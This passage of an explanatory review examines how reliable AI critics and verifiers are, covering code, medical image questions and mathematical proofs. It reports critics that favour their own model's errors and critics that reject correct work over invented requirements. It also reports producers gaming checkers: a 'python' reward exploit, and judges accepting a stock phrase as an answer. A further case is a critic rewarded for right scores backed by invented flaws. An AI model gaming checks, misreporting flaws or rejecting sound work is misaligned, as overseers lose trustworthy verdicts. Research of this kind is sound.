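In the main experiment, critics reviewed 1,819 answers, accepted 1,201 and rejected 618. Subtracting the other outcomes from the published totals leaves 593 rejections that the judges upheld and 25 that they overturned. The judges therefore sided with the critics in 96% of conflicts.

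Several features of the study helped them win:

- The answers contained many errors. Judges upheld objections to about a third of them, largely because half the producers were weak.
- Each critic reviewed answers to questions it had written, and a question counted only if the critic's own answer had survived criticism from every other model. GPT-3.5 managed this for 8 of its 44 topics. Critics therefore rarely faced problems they could not solve, which were the main source of false alarms for Zhou and colleagues.
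- Critics checked their own objections before submitting them and could revise them up to five times.
- A critic could win by showing that an answer was too unclear or incomplete to verify, even if its result was correct. It could also win if only one of several complaints was valid.

The reference standard also has weaknesses. A panel of the other six models settled most disputes, and people ruled only when the panel disagreed. Unanimity among models can be weaker evidence than it looks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. In one dispute, GPT-3.5 as a judge ruled for the producer while explaining that the critic's complaint was valid.

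To see how often these critics might be right with better producers, suppose every answer they accepted was correct. Their false-alarm rate would be 25 in 1,226, or 2%. If they also caught 80% of errors, they would be right in about 82% of conflicts with a producer that errs 10% of the time, but in only 55% with one that errs 3% of the time. The four strongest models in the table have error rates of roughly 1 to 3%.

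The supposition is too generous, because some of the accepted answers were wrong. Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism, and GPT-5.4 judged 160 of the 3,779 pairs to be incompatible. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Incompatible answers made up 14.5 to 18.3% of the pairs that included GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% of pairs between the four strongest models. The strong models may make few errors, or they may make the same errors, which this comparison would not reveal.

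### Critics that lean towards accepting or rejecting

Gupta and Joshi's review covers checkers that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Many of these checkers have access to the correct answer, unlike the critics in the other two studies, but they still make mistakes. The balance between false alarms and missed errors varies widely. The last column of the table assumes that the producing model errs 10% of the time.

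| Checker | Missed errors | False alarms | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares answers by fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 52% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 31% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 22% |

The first two checkers judged answers to the same 500 mathematics problems. The reward model's figures come from a different set, in which researchers created the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones.

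The critic is lenient, in that the share of wrong answers it accepts is larger than the share of correct answers it rejects. It would still be wrong most of the time when it contradicts this producer, so a lenient critic's objections are not necessarily trustworthy.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept too much or reject too much depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the type of checker. Programs that match answers mostly reject too much, because they fail to recognise correct answers in unfamiliar formats. Language models mostly accept too much, but tests written by a language model often reject correct code. The code reviewers in earlier sections fit this conclusion. Jin and Chen's critics rejected large amounts of correct code, while the Claude reviewers, whose instructions restricted what they could reject, mostly erred by accepting.

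Which direction of error is worse depends on how people use the verdicts. A developer reading objections wants high precision, which depends on the ratio of d to f. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − d. The difference, d − f, determines how strongly the rewards favor correct answers. By this measure, the reward model in the table (0.59) is better than the language model (0.50), although its precision is lower.

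That comparison assumes the errors are random. Missed errors become much more damaging when the producer can learn to cause them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the accuracy of the model trained on its verdicts fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Some language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. When researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer, Llama 3 70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time.

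## Medical image questions and critics that accept their own model's errors

Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of the producer, whereas Jin and colleagues compared models of similar size and asked whether a critic is worse at catching its own errors. Their study uses questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or how many lesions are visible. Jin and colleagues first released it in May 2026 and later revised it with newer models.

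Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a critic can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation. Checking a claim that a scan shows fluid in the left lung isn't easier in this way, because the critic has to look for the same finding in the same image.

The revised study covers six small open models, three of them built for medicine (MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision). The questions came from five datasets: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and MedXpert-QA. Each model answered the questions, then judged each of its own answers in a fresh conversation that contained only the image, the question and the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the answers with the datasets' answer keys to decide which were correct.

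The false-alarm rates below follow from the published missed-error rates and balanced accuracy. The last column assumes a producer that errs 10% of the time.

| Critic, judging its own answers | Missed errors | False alarms | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 3% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 7% | 18% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 17% | 13% |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 20% | 16% |
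| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 36% | 14% |

Missed errors were more common than false alarms in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 97% of the correct answers and 92% of the wrong ones. Stricter critics caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers, so none was much better than the others at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

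Phi-4, the strictest of the six, still accepted contradictory answers. Jin and colleagues took 68 yes-or-no questions on which it had approved one answer and showed it the opposite answer. It approved that answer too in 63 cases.

The critics also relied on the image less than the task requires. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one in the same dataset, the critics still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70% of the correct ones. Some of the original answers may also have been true of the new image, but the swap did little to separate wrong answers from correct ones.

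These rates are not a good guide to everyday pictures. Five of the models that Jin and colleagues tested on general image benchmarks accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often there than on medical images.

### Results by type of question

The May version sorted the questions into seven types. The table gives simple averages over its five datasets and six models.

| Type of question | Producer correct | Missed errors | False alarms |
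|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of scan or image | 51% | 82% | 9% |
| Organ or body part | 41% | 81% | 11% |
| Presence of a disease or finding | 36% | 83% | 15% |
| Position or side | 34% | 81% | 11% |
| Cause or clinical implication | 38% | 79% | 11% |
| Choice between possible diagnoses | 32% | 83% | 13% |
| Counting and measuring | 36% | 71% | 14% |

Critics did best on counting and measuring questions, but even there they accepted most wrong answers. Their averages on the other six question types differ by no more than four points. These small differences mean little because some averages include very small groups, such as two VQA-RAD questions about choosing between diagnoses.

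The May version nevertheless recommends light self-checking for questions about the kind of scan or the organ, and advises against trusting it for questions about diagnosis and causes. Much of the difference between these question types comes from how accurate the producers were. On SLAKE questions about the kind of scan, the critics' verdicts were right 87% of the time, but the producers' answers were right 86% of the time, and the critics missed 66% of the errors.

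One critic in this group, Lingshu, got a perfect score. It accepted all its correct answers and rejected all its wrong ones, but there were only about three wrong ones.

### Leniency or a preference for its own errors

A critic that accepts 80% of its own errors may accept other models' errors at the same rate. To find out, Jin and colleagues gave each of the six critics the wrong answers of all six producers on all five datasets, for a total of 180 combinations. The prompt was always the same and did not reveal which model had written the answer.

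Suppose a critic accepts 80% of its own errors and 60% of another model's. Its own errors might be more convincing to any reader, in which case other critics should accept more of them too. The researchers' statistical model accounts for this across all pairs of critics and producers. It estimates how lenient each critic is, how convincing each producer's errors are, and how much the odds of acceptance rise when the critic and producer are the same model.

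All six critics had higher odds of accepting an error when it came from their own model, by factors of 2.32 to 8.53, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of the six results. A critic that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would accept 78% of its own at the smallest factor and 93% at the largest.

The May version reported a more dramatic number, that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 57 times higher when the producer was wrong. That is weak evidence of whose errors a critic accepts, because a critic that approved everything would misjudge every wrong answer and no correct ones, whoever wrote them.

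Even the newer result could arise without the critic recognising or preferring its own work. A model has already failed the questions behind its own errors once, but it may know the answer to a question that another model got wrong. When the models answered again without seeing their first answer, 79% of the new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it. Hiding the producer's name cannot remove an error that the producer and critic share, just as critics in the debate experiments inherited the producer's account of a problem.

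*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested text models on mathematics, puzzles and general knowledge, and found that critics also accepted more wrong answers from other models when the two models' solutions were similar. This held both within model families (24 pairings) and across them (108 pairings). Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept errors from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept errors from other families.

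One reason may be that recent models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model checks its work this way, any errors left in its final answer are ones it has already missed once.

### What silence and objections are worth

When a critic misses most errors, the absence of a conflict is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. If 60% of a producer's answers are wrong, roughly the share in the May version, 40% are correct before review. On average, the six critics missed 71% of errors and flagged 19% of correct answers as wrong. At those rates, only 43% of the answers they accept would be correct.

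A same-model critic catches fewer errors, so its objections would be less reliable if it raised as many false alarms as an unrelated critic. The May version suggests that it raises fewer. Using other models as critics instead of the producer's own lowered the missed-error rate by about 12 to 20 points, depending on the type of question. With 60% of answers wrong, that drop alone should have cut mistaken verdicts by 7 to 12 points. They fell by only 2 to 5 points, so the other critics must have rejected more correct answers.

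If a producer errs 10% of the time, a rough estimate from the published ranges is that a same-model critic would be right in about 16% of conflicts and a different critic in 11 to 17%. Changing the critic produced more objections, but they were probably no more reliable. Jin and colleagues describe cross-checking as a partial remedy, which is fair for missed errors, but it helped less with telling right answers from wrong ones.

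Results were better on text tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that critics from a different model family than the producer did more than same-family critics to raise the share of accepted answers that were correct, and that self-checking helped least. The benefit was largest in mathematics and logic, where a critic can test an answer without repeating all the work. It was smaller for factual recall, where the critic needs the same knowledge as the producer, as it does for the medical questions.

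Medical models also missed fewer errors on disease and diagnosis questions than general models of the same size from a related family. Their miss rate was about 20 points lower in one pair and 40 points lower in the other. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers for every type of question.

### Asking the same critic again

A second check may not help, even if the first misses 70% of errors. Han (2026) explains why in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Han considers a system that releases an answer only if all of several checks accept it. Some errors are more likely than others to pass a check, and those are the ones left for the next check.

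The middle and last columns of the table both describe a critic that accepts 70 of 100 wrong answers on the first check. In the middle column, every error has a 70% chance of passing each check. In the last column, 60 errors are in the critic's blind spot and always pass, while each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of passing each check.

| Number of checks | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left with a blind spot |
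|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 49 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 34 | 61 |
| 10 | 3 | 60 |

One check cannot distinguish the two cases. After ten checks, the first critic has caught nearly every error, while the second has caught almost none beyond those it found on the first check. If half of the producer's answers were correct and the second critic never rejected a correct one, at most 62.5% of the answers it accepted would be correct, however many checks it ran.

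A team can measure the problem by running the critic twice on errors that its own producer has made. If m₁ is the share accepted on a single check and m₂ the share accepted both times, the correlation between the two verdicts is

(m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)).

For the blind-spot critic, this is (0.625 − 0.49) / 0.21, or about 0.64. A value of 0 means a second check is as useful as the first, and a value of 1 means it adds nothing. Han warns that one cannot tell from two checks whether an error always passes or only nearly always, so the limit on what further checks can achieve remains unknown.

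Extra checks can make the accepted answers less reliable. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers are correct, and a single check accepts on average 67% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Accepted answers are correct 69% of the time after one check and 79% after five, but only 62% after twenty. By then, the critic has eliminated most of the correct answers that it sometimes rejects, while the errors that it almost never rejects remain. Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

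In the medical study's test on real models, 76% of errors still got through a majority vote over nine verdicts from the same critic. The researchers ran the model at its least random setting, so the nine verdicts were probably nearly identical. More varied runs might have helped a little more.

Using the verdicts as feedback worked no better. Jin and colleagues let each model revise its answers over five rounds after reading its own critic's verdict and explanation. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had been accepted by the critic, and the models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9%.

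A critic from another company may still share the producing model's errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each correctly chose the better of two responses 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the standard formula, n judges with average correlation ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which here is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong about the same 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

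Faulty answer keys could explain some of this overlap, because accurate judges all disagree with a wrong key. This matters most for judges with few real errors, which may be partly why leading models looked so alike.

Small open models made different mistakes from the leading models. The error correlation between a leading model and a small one averaged only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made many more errors, which limited the benefit of their independence. A majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right 93.3% of the time, slightly more often than the mixed panel of eleven, which was right 91.5% of the time.

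### A repair that changes what the critic looks for

Jin and colleagues also built a procedure called MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that the critic has accepted. It uses the same model throughout, but each step sees only part of the information:

- The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
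- In a fresh conversation, the model sees the image and that question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
- The model then sees the observation and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports.

If the original answer places a growth in the left lung and the new one places it in the right, the second step only has to report which side the growth is on. The acceptance stands only if that report supports the original answer.

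MirageCheck cut the average rate of missed errors from 71% to 45%. The best existing method tested, which also has the model form a view before it sees the answer, left the rate at 59%. On PMC-VQA, MirageCheck withdrew 44% of the mistaken acceptances and 19% of the correct ones, so it did more than make the critic stricter at random. In the feedback loop, it raised average final accuracy from 38.6% to 41.3%. It needed about nine model calls per answer.

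False alarms rose too, from an average of 19% to 36%. Since detected errors and false alarms both nearly doubled, rejection precision did not improve. With a producer that errs 10% of the time, the critic would be right in about 15% of conflicts with or without MirageCheck. MirageCheck does make the critic's acceptances more reliable. If the producer errs 60% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 43% to 49%.

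## Mathematical proofs and the sorting of real from invented gaps

MirageCheck rechecked the answers that a critic had accepted. Several groups working on mathematical proofs have instead rechecked a critic's objections, because it is often hard to tell whether an objection to a proof is sound.

An answer key cannot settle a dispute over a proof, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The producer writes both numbers as 2k + 1 and adds them to get 4k + 2, which is even. Using the same letter twice assumes that the two numbers are equal, so the proof covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5. This gap is real but minor, because calling the second number 2m + 1 repairs it. A critic might also object that the proof ignores negative odd numbers, but that gap is invented, because k can be negative. If the producer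 had instead tried a few pairs and claimed that the rest follow, the gap would be fatal, although the conclusion would still be true.

Whether a gap in a proof is minor or fatal depends on how hard it is to repair. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but whose solutions they have not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for referees who were unsure how to classify a gap. They were to call it minor if they were confident enough in a mathematician in the field being able to fix it that the correction would need no review. Poor writing or missing citations could not push a correct proof below "minor revisions".

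Referees graded 39 proofs by four AI systems in that batch. They often found that a proof covered the routine parts in great detail but the hardest step only briefly, sometimes by citing a paper that does not contain the claimed result. A critic of such a proof has to find the one doubtful sentence among pages of correct detail, then read the cited paper to check whether the doubt is justified.

### ProofCouncil's critic against human referees

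*ProofCouncil* describes one of the four systems, in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises a proof and another criticises each version. The critic has a memory of earlier rounds, which the system resets every three rounds. When a critic with a memory accepts the proof, a fresh critic audits it, and the system counts the problem as solved only if the fresh critic accepts it too.

Three problems from the batch show the critic in trouble:

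| Problem | Critic | Referees |
|---|---|---|
| P3 (probability) | Rejected every version | Correct up to minor revisions |
| P8 (matroids) | Accepted the proof | Rejected it |
| P10 (von Neumann algebras) | With memory, accepted versions in seven rounds; fresh, rejected all of them | Major revisions |

**P3** looks like a plain false alarm, but the problem is unusual. A set of coins has weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the coins that land heads have at least a probability p of weighing p or more in total. The value 0.4 fails because, with three equal coins, at least two must land heads, which happens only 35.2% of the time.

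ProofCouncil's solution showed that every p between 1/3 and 1 fails, apart from 1/2, and that p works if it equals 1/k for a whole number k, or 2/k for k of at least 6. That leaves values such as 0.3 undecided. The mathematicians who set the problem had no complete answer either. They had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that proving it up to 1/3 may be about as hard as settling a conjecture open for almost 40 years.

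The critic had to judge whether the solution was complete as well as correct, and by that standard it had grounds to reject this one. The referees judged what the solution proved, which they found correct and new. The two sides may have disagreed about what the task required rather than about the mathematics.

**P8** is the question of whether a certain symmetry extends from one structure to a larger one. The answer is yes, but ProofCouncil's proof relied on an assertion presented as already in the literature. Of the two sources cited for it, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the assertion is probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions.

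ProofCouncil's developers later had GPT-5.5 Pro reread the proof. The model partly identified the weak point but treated it as minor, much as the Claude code reviewers accepted patches after identifying real defects in them.

**P10** distinguishes a fresh critic from one that has watched the author respond to its complaints. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the submitted proof, so the fresh critic was right not to accept it. The other kind of critic may start to judge the author's responses instead of the proof. However, all the versions were attempts at the same problem, so they are closer to one case than to seven.

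These results cover only nine problems, because technical errors left ProofCouncil with no solution to the tenth. If the critic was right about the six problems not in the table, it rejected one of six correct solutions and accepted one of three wrong ones. With so few cases, the critic's actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from under 1% to 64%, and its missed-error rate from 1% to 91%.

The developers also tried ProofCouncil on 30 unsolved problems from researchers, who have reviewed 21 of the results. No reviewer found a false proof among the solutions that claimed to answer the stated problem, but two solutions solved an easier version of the problem. The critic shares the author's reading of a problem, so it is unlikely to catch this kind of error.

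Producers have since improved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that *ProofCouncil*'s system passed nine of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch in October 2026. The problems and the scoring rule had changed, so the results from the two batches cannot be combined. But a producer that fails on one problem in ten leaves its critic few real errors to find.

### Checking a proof in pieces

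The First Proof referees also wrote down what was wrong with each proof, so a critic's reasons can be scored as well as its verdicts. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, selected 16 of the 39 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, and merged the referees' complaints into a list of 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections were on the list. Those rates imply roughly 13 errors found and four objections that no referee had raised.

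Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs that the referees agreed were seriously flawed or essentially flawless. This made the task easier in one respect, because it excluded proofs with minor gaps, which a critic is most likely to misjudge. They also used a model to determine which objections matched the list.

Their own method has a model rewrite the proof as short blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and connecting argument, and then check each block separately. In one contest solution, an earlier result shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The critic detected the mismatch when both statements were in the same block. On the First Proof set, this method raised the share of errors found from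 54% to 66% with almost no change in precision.

### Proposing errors first and rating them afterwards

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider a team that has many AI-written proofs, few of them correct, and not enough experts to read them all. Discarding a correct proof could lose a discovery, so the team limits the false-alarm rate and looks for the critic that catches the most wrong proofs within that limit.

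Their system, OSVerify, has one model search for errors and a second decide which of them matter:

1. A model splits the proof in two and then splits each half again, unless a part is already too small to divide. Counting the whole proof and the halves, this gives up to seven pieces.
2. For each piece, a *proposer* lists every error it can find, with the full proof in view. It is meant to miss as little as possible, so many of its suggestions are trivial or false.
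3. A *validator* takes one suggested error at a time, again with the full proof in view. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial enough to invalidate the proof. It repeats this judgment 16 times.
4. The share of "substantial" judgments becomes that error's rating, and the highest rating becomes the proof's rejection score.

If G(x, y) is the set of errors suggested for a proof y of a problem x, the score is

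s(x, y) = max over e in G(x, y) of P(validator rates e as substantial).

The critic rejects the proof when s, the highest share of "substantial" judgments received by any suggested error, reaches a threshold t. The highest share is used because a single fatal error invalidates a proof. For instance, if three suggested errors receive 1, 4 and 14 "substantial" judgments out of 16, s is 14/16, or 0.875, and the critic rejects the proof at a threshold of 0.8. Without the third suggestion, s would be 0.25 and the proof would pass.

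This division of labor works only if an alleged error is easier to judge than a whole proof. In a test on First Proof problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong proof a higher rejection score than a correct one about 68% of the time. When it rated alleged errors, it scored a substantial one above an insubstantial one about 90% of the time. The second figure is reliable only if another model, GPT-6 Astra, correctly decided which errors were substantial.

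Nie and colleagues also trained the validator, using 1,687 alleged errors. If a proof was known to be valid, they labeled every alleged error in it insubstantial. If the proof was invalid, they showed an untrained validator the reference answer and sampled its judgment of each alleged error five times. They kept the alleged error as substantial if at least three of the five judgments agreed, and discarded it otherwise. During training, the validator earned a reward when its verdict matched the label.

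For errors labeled insubstantial, the validator received the same reward whether it answered "not real" or "minor". Training therefore rewarded it for identifying objections that invalidate a proof, but not for distinguishing invented flaws from minor ones.

The tests used three sets of proofs. Putnam100 comes from an American university mathematics contest, Hard2Verify from olympiads and similar contests, and FirstProof-Eval from First Proof's first two batches. Nie and colleagues chose older, weaker critics to imitate a situation in which the problems are too hard for the critic. The table gives the missed-error rates for gpt-oss-120b with false alarms limited to 5%. The comparison method, voting, collects 16 verdicts on the whole proof and rejects it if enough of them are negative.

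| Proofs | Correct | Wrong | Missed by voting | Missed by OSVerify | Missed with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 | 58 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 37 | 163 | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 | 59 | 64% | 42% | 38% |

Voting still performed worse after the number of verdicts rose from 16 to 64, which left its results on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval almost unchanged.

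For experts, the benefit is fewer wrong proofs to read. Compared with voting, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong proofs that reached them by 46% on average, and by 57% with the trained validator. In the letters used earlier, the number of proofs an expert reads for each correct one is

1 + e(1 − d) / ((1 − e)(1 − f)).

If 90% of the proofs are wrong, an expert without a critic reads ten proofs for every correct one. At the FirstProof-Eval rates, that falls to 7.1 with voting, 5.0 with OSVerify and 4.6 with the trained validator.

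The experts never see the rejected proofs, so the critic's rejections always stand. That is reasonable when 90% of the proofs are wrong, because about 99% of OSVerify's rejections would then be right. If the producer erred 10% of the time, only about 56% of the rejections would be right, assuming the critic raised as many false alarms as it is allowed.

A 5% limit on false alarms allows only one among 35 correct proofs, so a single proof can shift the threshold and every result that depends on it. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same proofs they used to measure performance, which a team could not do in practice. When they repeated the Putnam test with a threshold set on 100 other correct solutions, OSVerify rejected 2 of the 50 correct proofs and 45 of the 58 wrong ones. Voting, held to the same limit, rejected no proofs. They did not run this test on research-level proofs.

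The Putnam results may also overstate the critic's ability. The correct proofs are official solutions and the wrong ones were written by language models, so a validator could tell some of them apart by style. The official solutions are also public, and the models may have seen them in training. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the proofs, training the validator did not help. Nie and colleagues say this is because the proposer had already found about as many of the errors as it could.

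Even expert labels on proofs need checking. Hard2Verify originally labeled 42 of its 200 solutions as valid, but Nie and colleagues re-examined all 200 and found that five of those 42 were invalid. One of the five solutions claims that when a rectangle is cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A square with one rectangle filling its top half and two squares below disproves this, because the cut between the two squares stops halfway. Under the original labels, a critic that spotted this mistake would have been marked as raising a false alarm.

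Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that claim to solve major problems. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions held once the mistakes were corrected. A team that discarded the papers because of these mistakes would have lost 11 sound results. Nie and colleagues don't report how many of OSVerify's objections to these papers were wrong.

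### Training a critic to report only flaws that exist

OSVerify checks objections to reach a better verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar check to improve the reasons behind the verdict.

Their critic reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. In the first stage of training, the critic's reward depended on how close its score s′ came to an expert's score s:

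score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|.

If the expert and the critic both give a proof 0.5, the critic earns the full reward even if the problems it lists do not exist. Training can therefore reward a right verdict with false reasons, like the critic's in "Blocked Points".

To close the loophole, mathematicians graded a sample of the critic's analyses, and DeepSeek used the grades to train a second checker, the *meta-verifier*. It judges whether the alleged problems exist and whether they justify the score. The critic's new reward is the product of three parts:

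reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's grade.

A correct score supported by invented problems now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the analysis a grade of 0.

The check raised the average grade of the critic's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. The better analyses still help someone who has to repair the proof.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the meta-verifier gave the grades both in training and in this measurement. Some of the improvement may come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier grades highly. Shao and colleagues report no separate count by mathematicians of the invented flaws that remained.

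DeepSeek then used the two models together to label new proofs for training. The critic analyzed each proof many times, and several runs of the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received a low score only if the vote upheld enough of the analyses giving that score. It received full marks if no reported problem was upheld, and unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

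### Objections about conventions and generality

Some objections are hard to classify as true or false because they concern what the proof is supposed to cover. The economist Moran Koren, in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results about a scheme for correcting university grades and had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, try to refute them. Koren describes Codex as "brilliant and unreliable". A substantial fraction of its objections were wrong, in three typical ways:

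- It treated a standard convention as an error.
- It demanded more generality than the result needed.
- It read too much into degenerate cases.

The simple claim that the average of a list of numbers is never larger than the largest number in it can illustrate all three. A critic might object that "average" could mean the median, that the proof does not cover infinite lists, or that the claim makes no sense for an empty list. None of these objections gives a reader cause to doubt the result. They resemble the requirements that critics added to short Python functions, but mathematicians leave more of their assumptions unstated, so a critic can find more to object to.

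Codex also made three good objections. It gave a small example in which a property held only on average, although Claude had claimed it would always hold. It showed that a payment scheme could not balance its budget and that a special construction was unnecessary because the standard method already had the desired property.

Koren advises looking at the form of the objection. A genuine one usually includes a concrete counterexample or identifies a specific step that does not follow, while a false one tends to come from a different convention or a request for conditions that are already standard. The reader still has to check the algebra, because a critic can get a concrete example wrong, as with the fabricated code traces in the debate experiments. Koren did not count the objections of each kind. The evidence comes from one person working on one problem, and the mathematics remains unverified.

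### What a machine-checked proof settles

A formal proof can settle a dispute about the reasoning. In a language such as Lean, every statement has one exact meaning, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. If a critic marks a step as invalid and Lean accepts it, the critic is wrong. If Lean rejects a proof, the critic is not necessarily right, because the cause may be a fatal error or a detail that the author left out.

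The effort of translating proofs into a formal language has limited the use of this method. Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formalising research mathematics can take months or years of expert work, even with considerable help from AI. The effort required is falling, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote a Lean version of the main parts of one of ProofCouncil's results.

The result concerns a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős. If you divide each member of a set of n positive whole numbers by the greatest common divisor it shares with each member in turn, how few different results can you get? ProofCouncil proved that the smallest possible number grows roughly like the square root of n. The Lean version confirms this rate of growth, but only the ordinary written proof supports a more exact upper bound, so a critic who disputes that bound could still be right.

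A formal proof also does not establish that the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a theorem that a − b is never negative is true there but false in ordinary arithmetic. ProofCouncil's developers checked the meaning of their formal statements by hand. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise noted that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statements of ten results from OpenAI match the open problems. Lean would have accepted correct formal versions of the two ProofCouncil solutions that answered easier questions, and only someone who knew the intended question could have objected.
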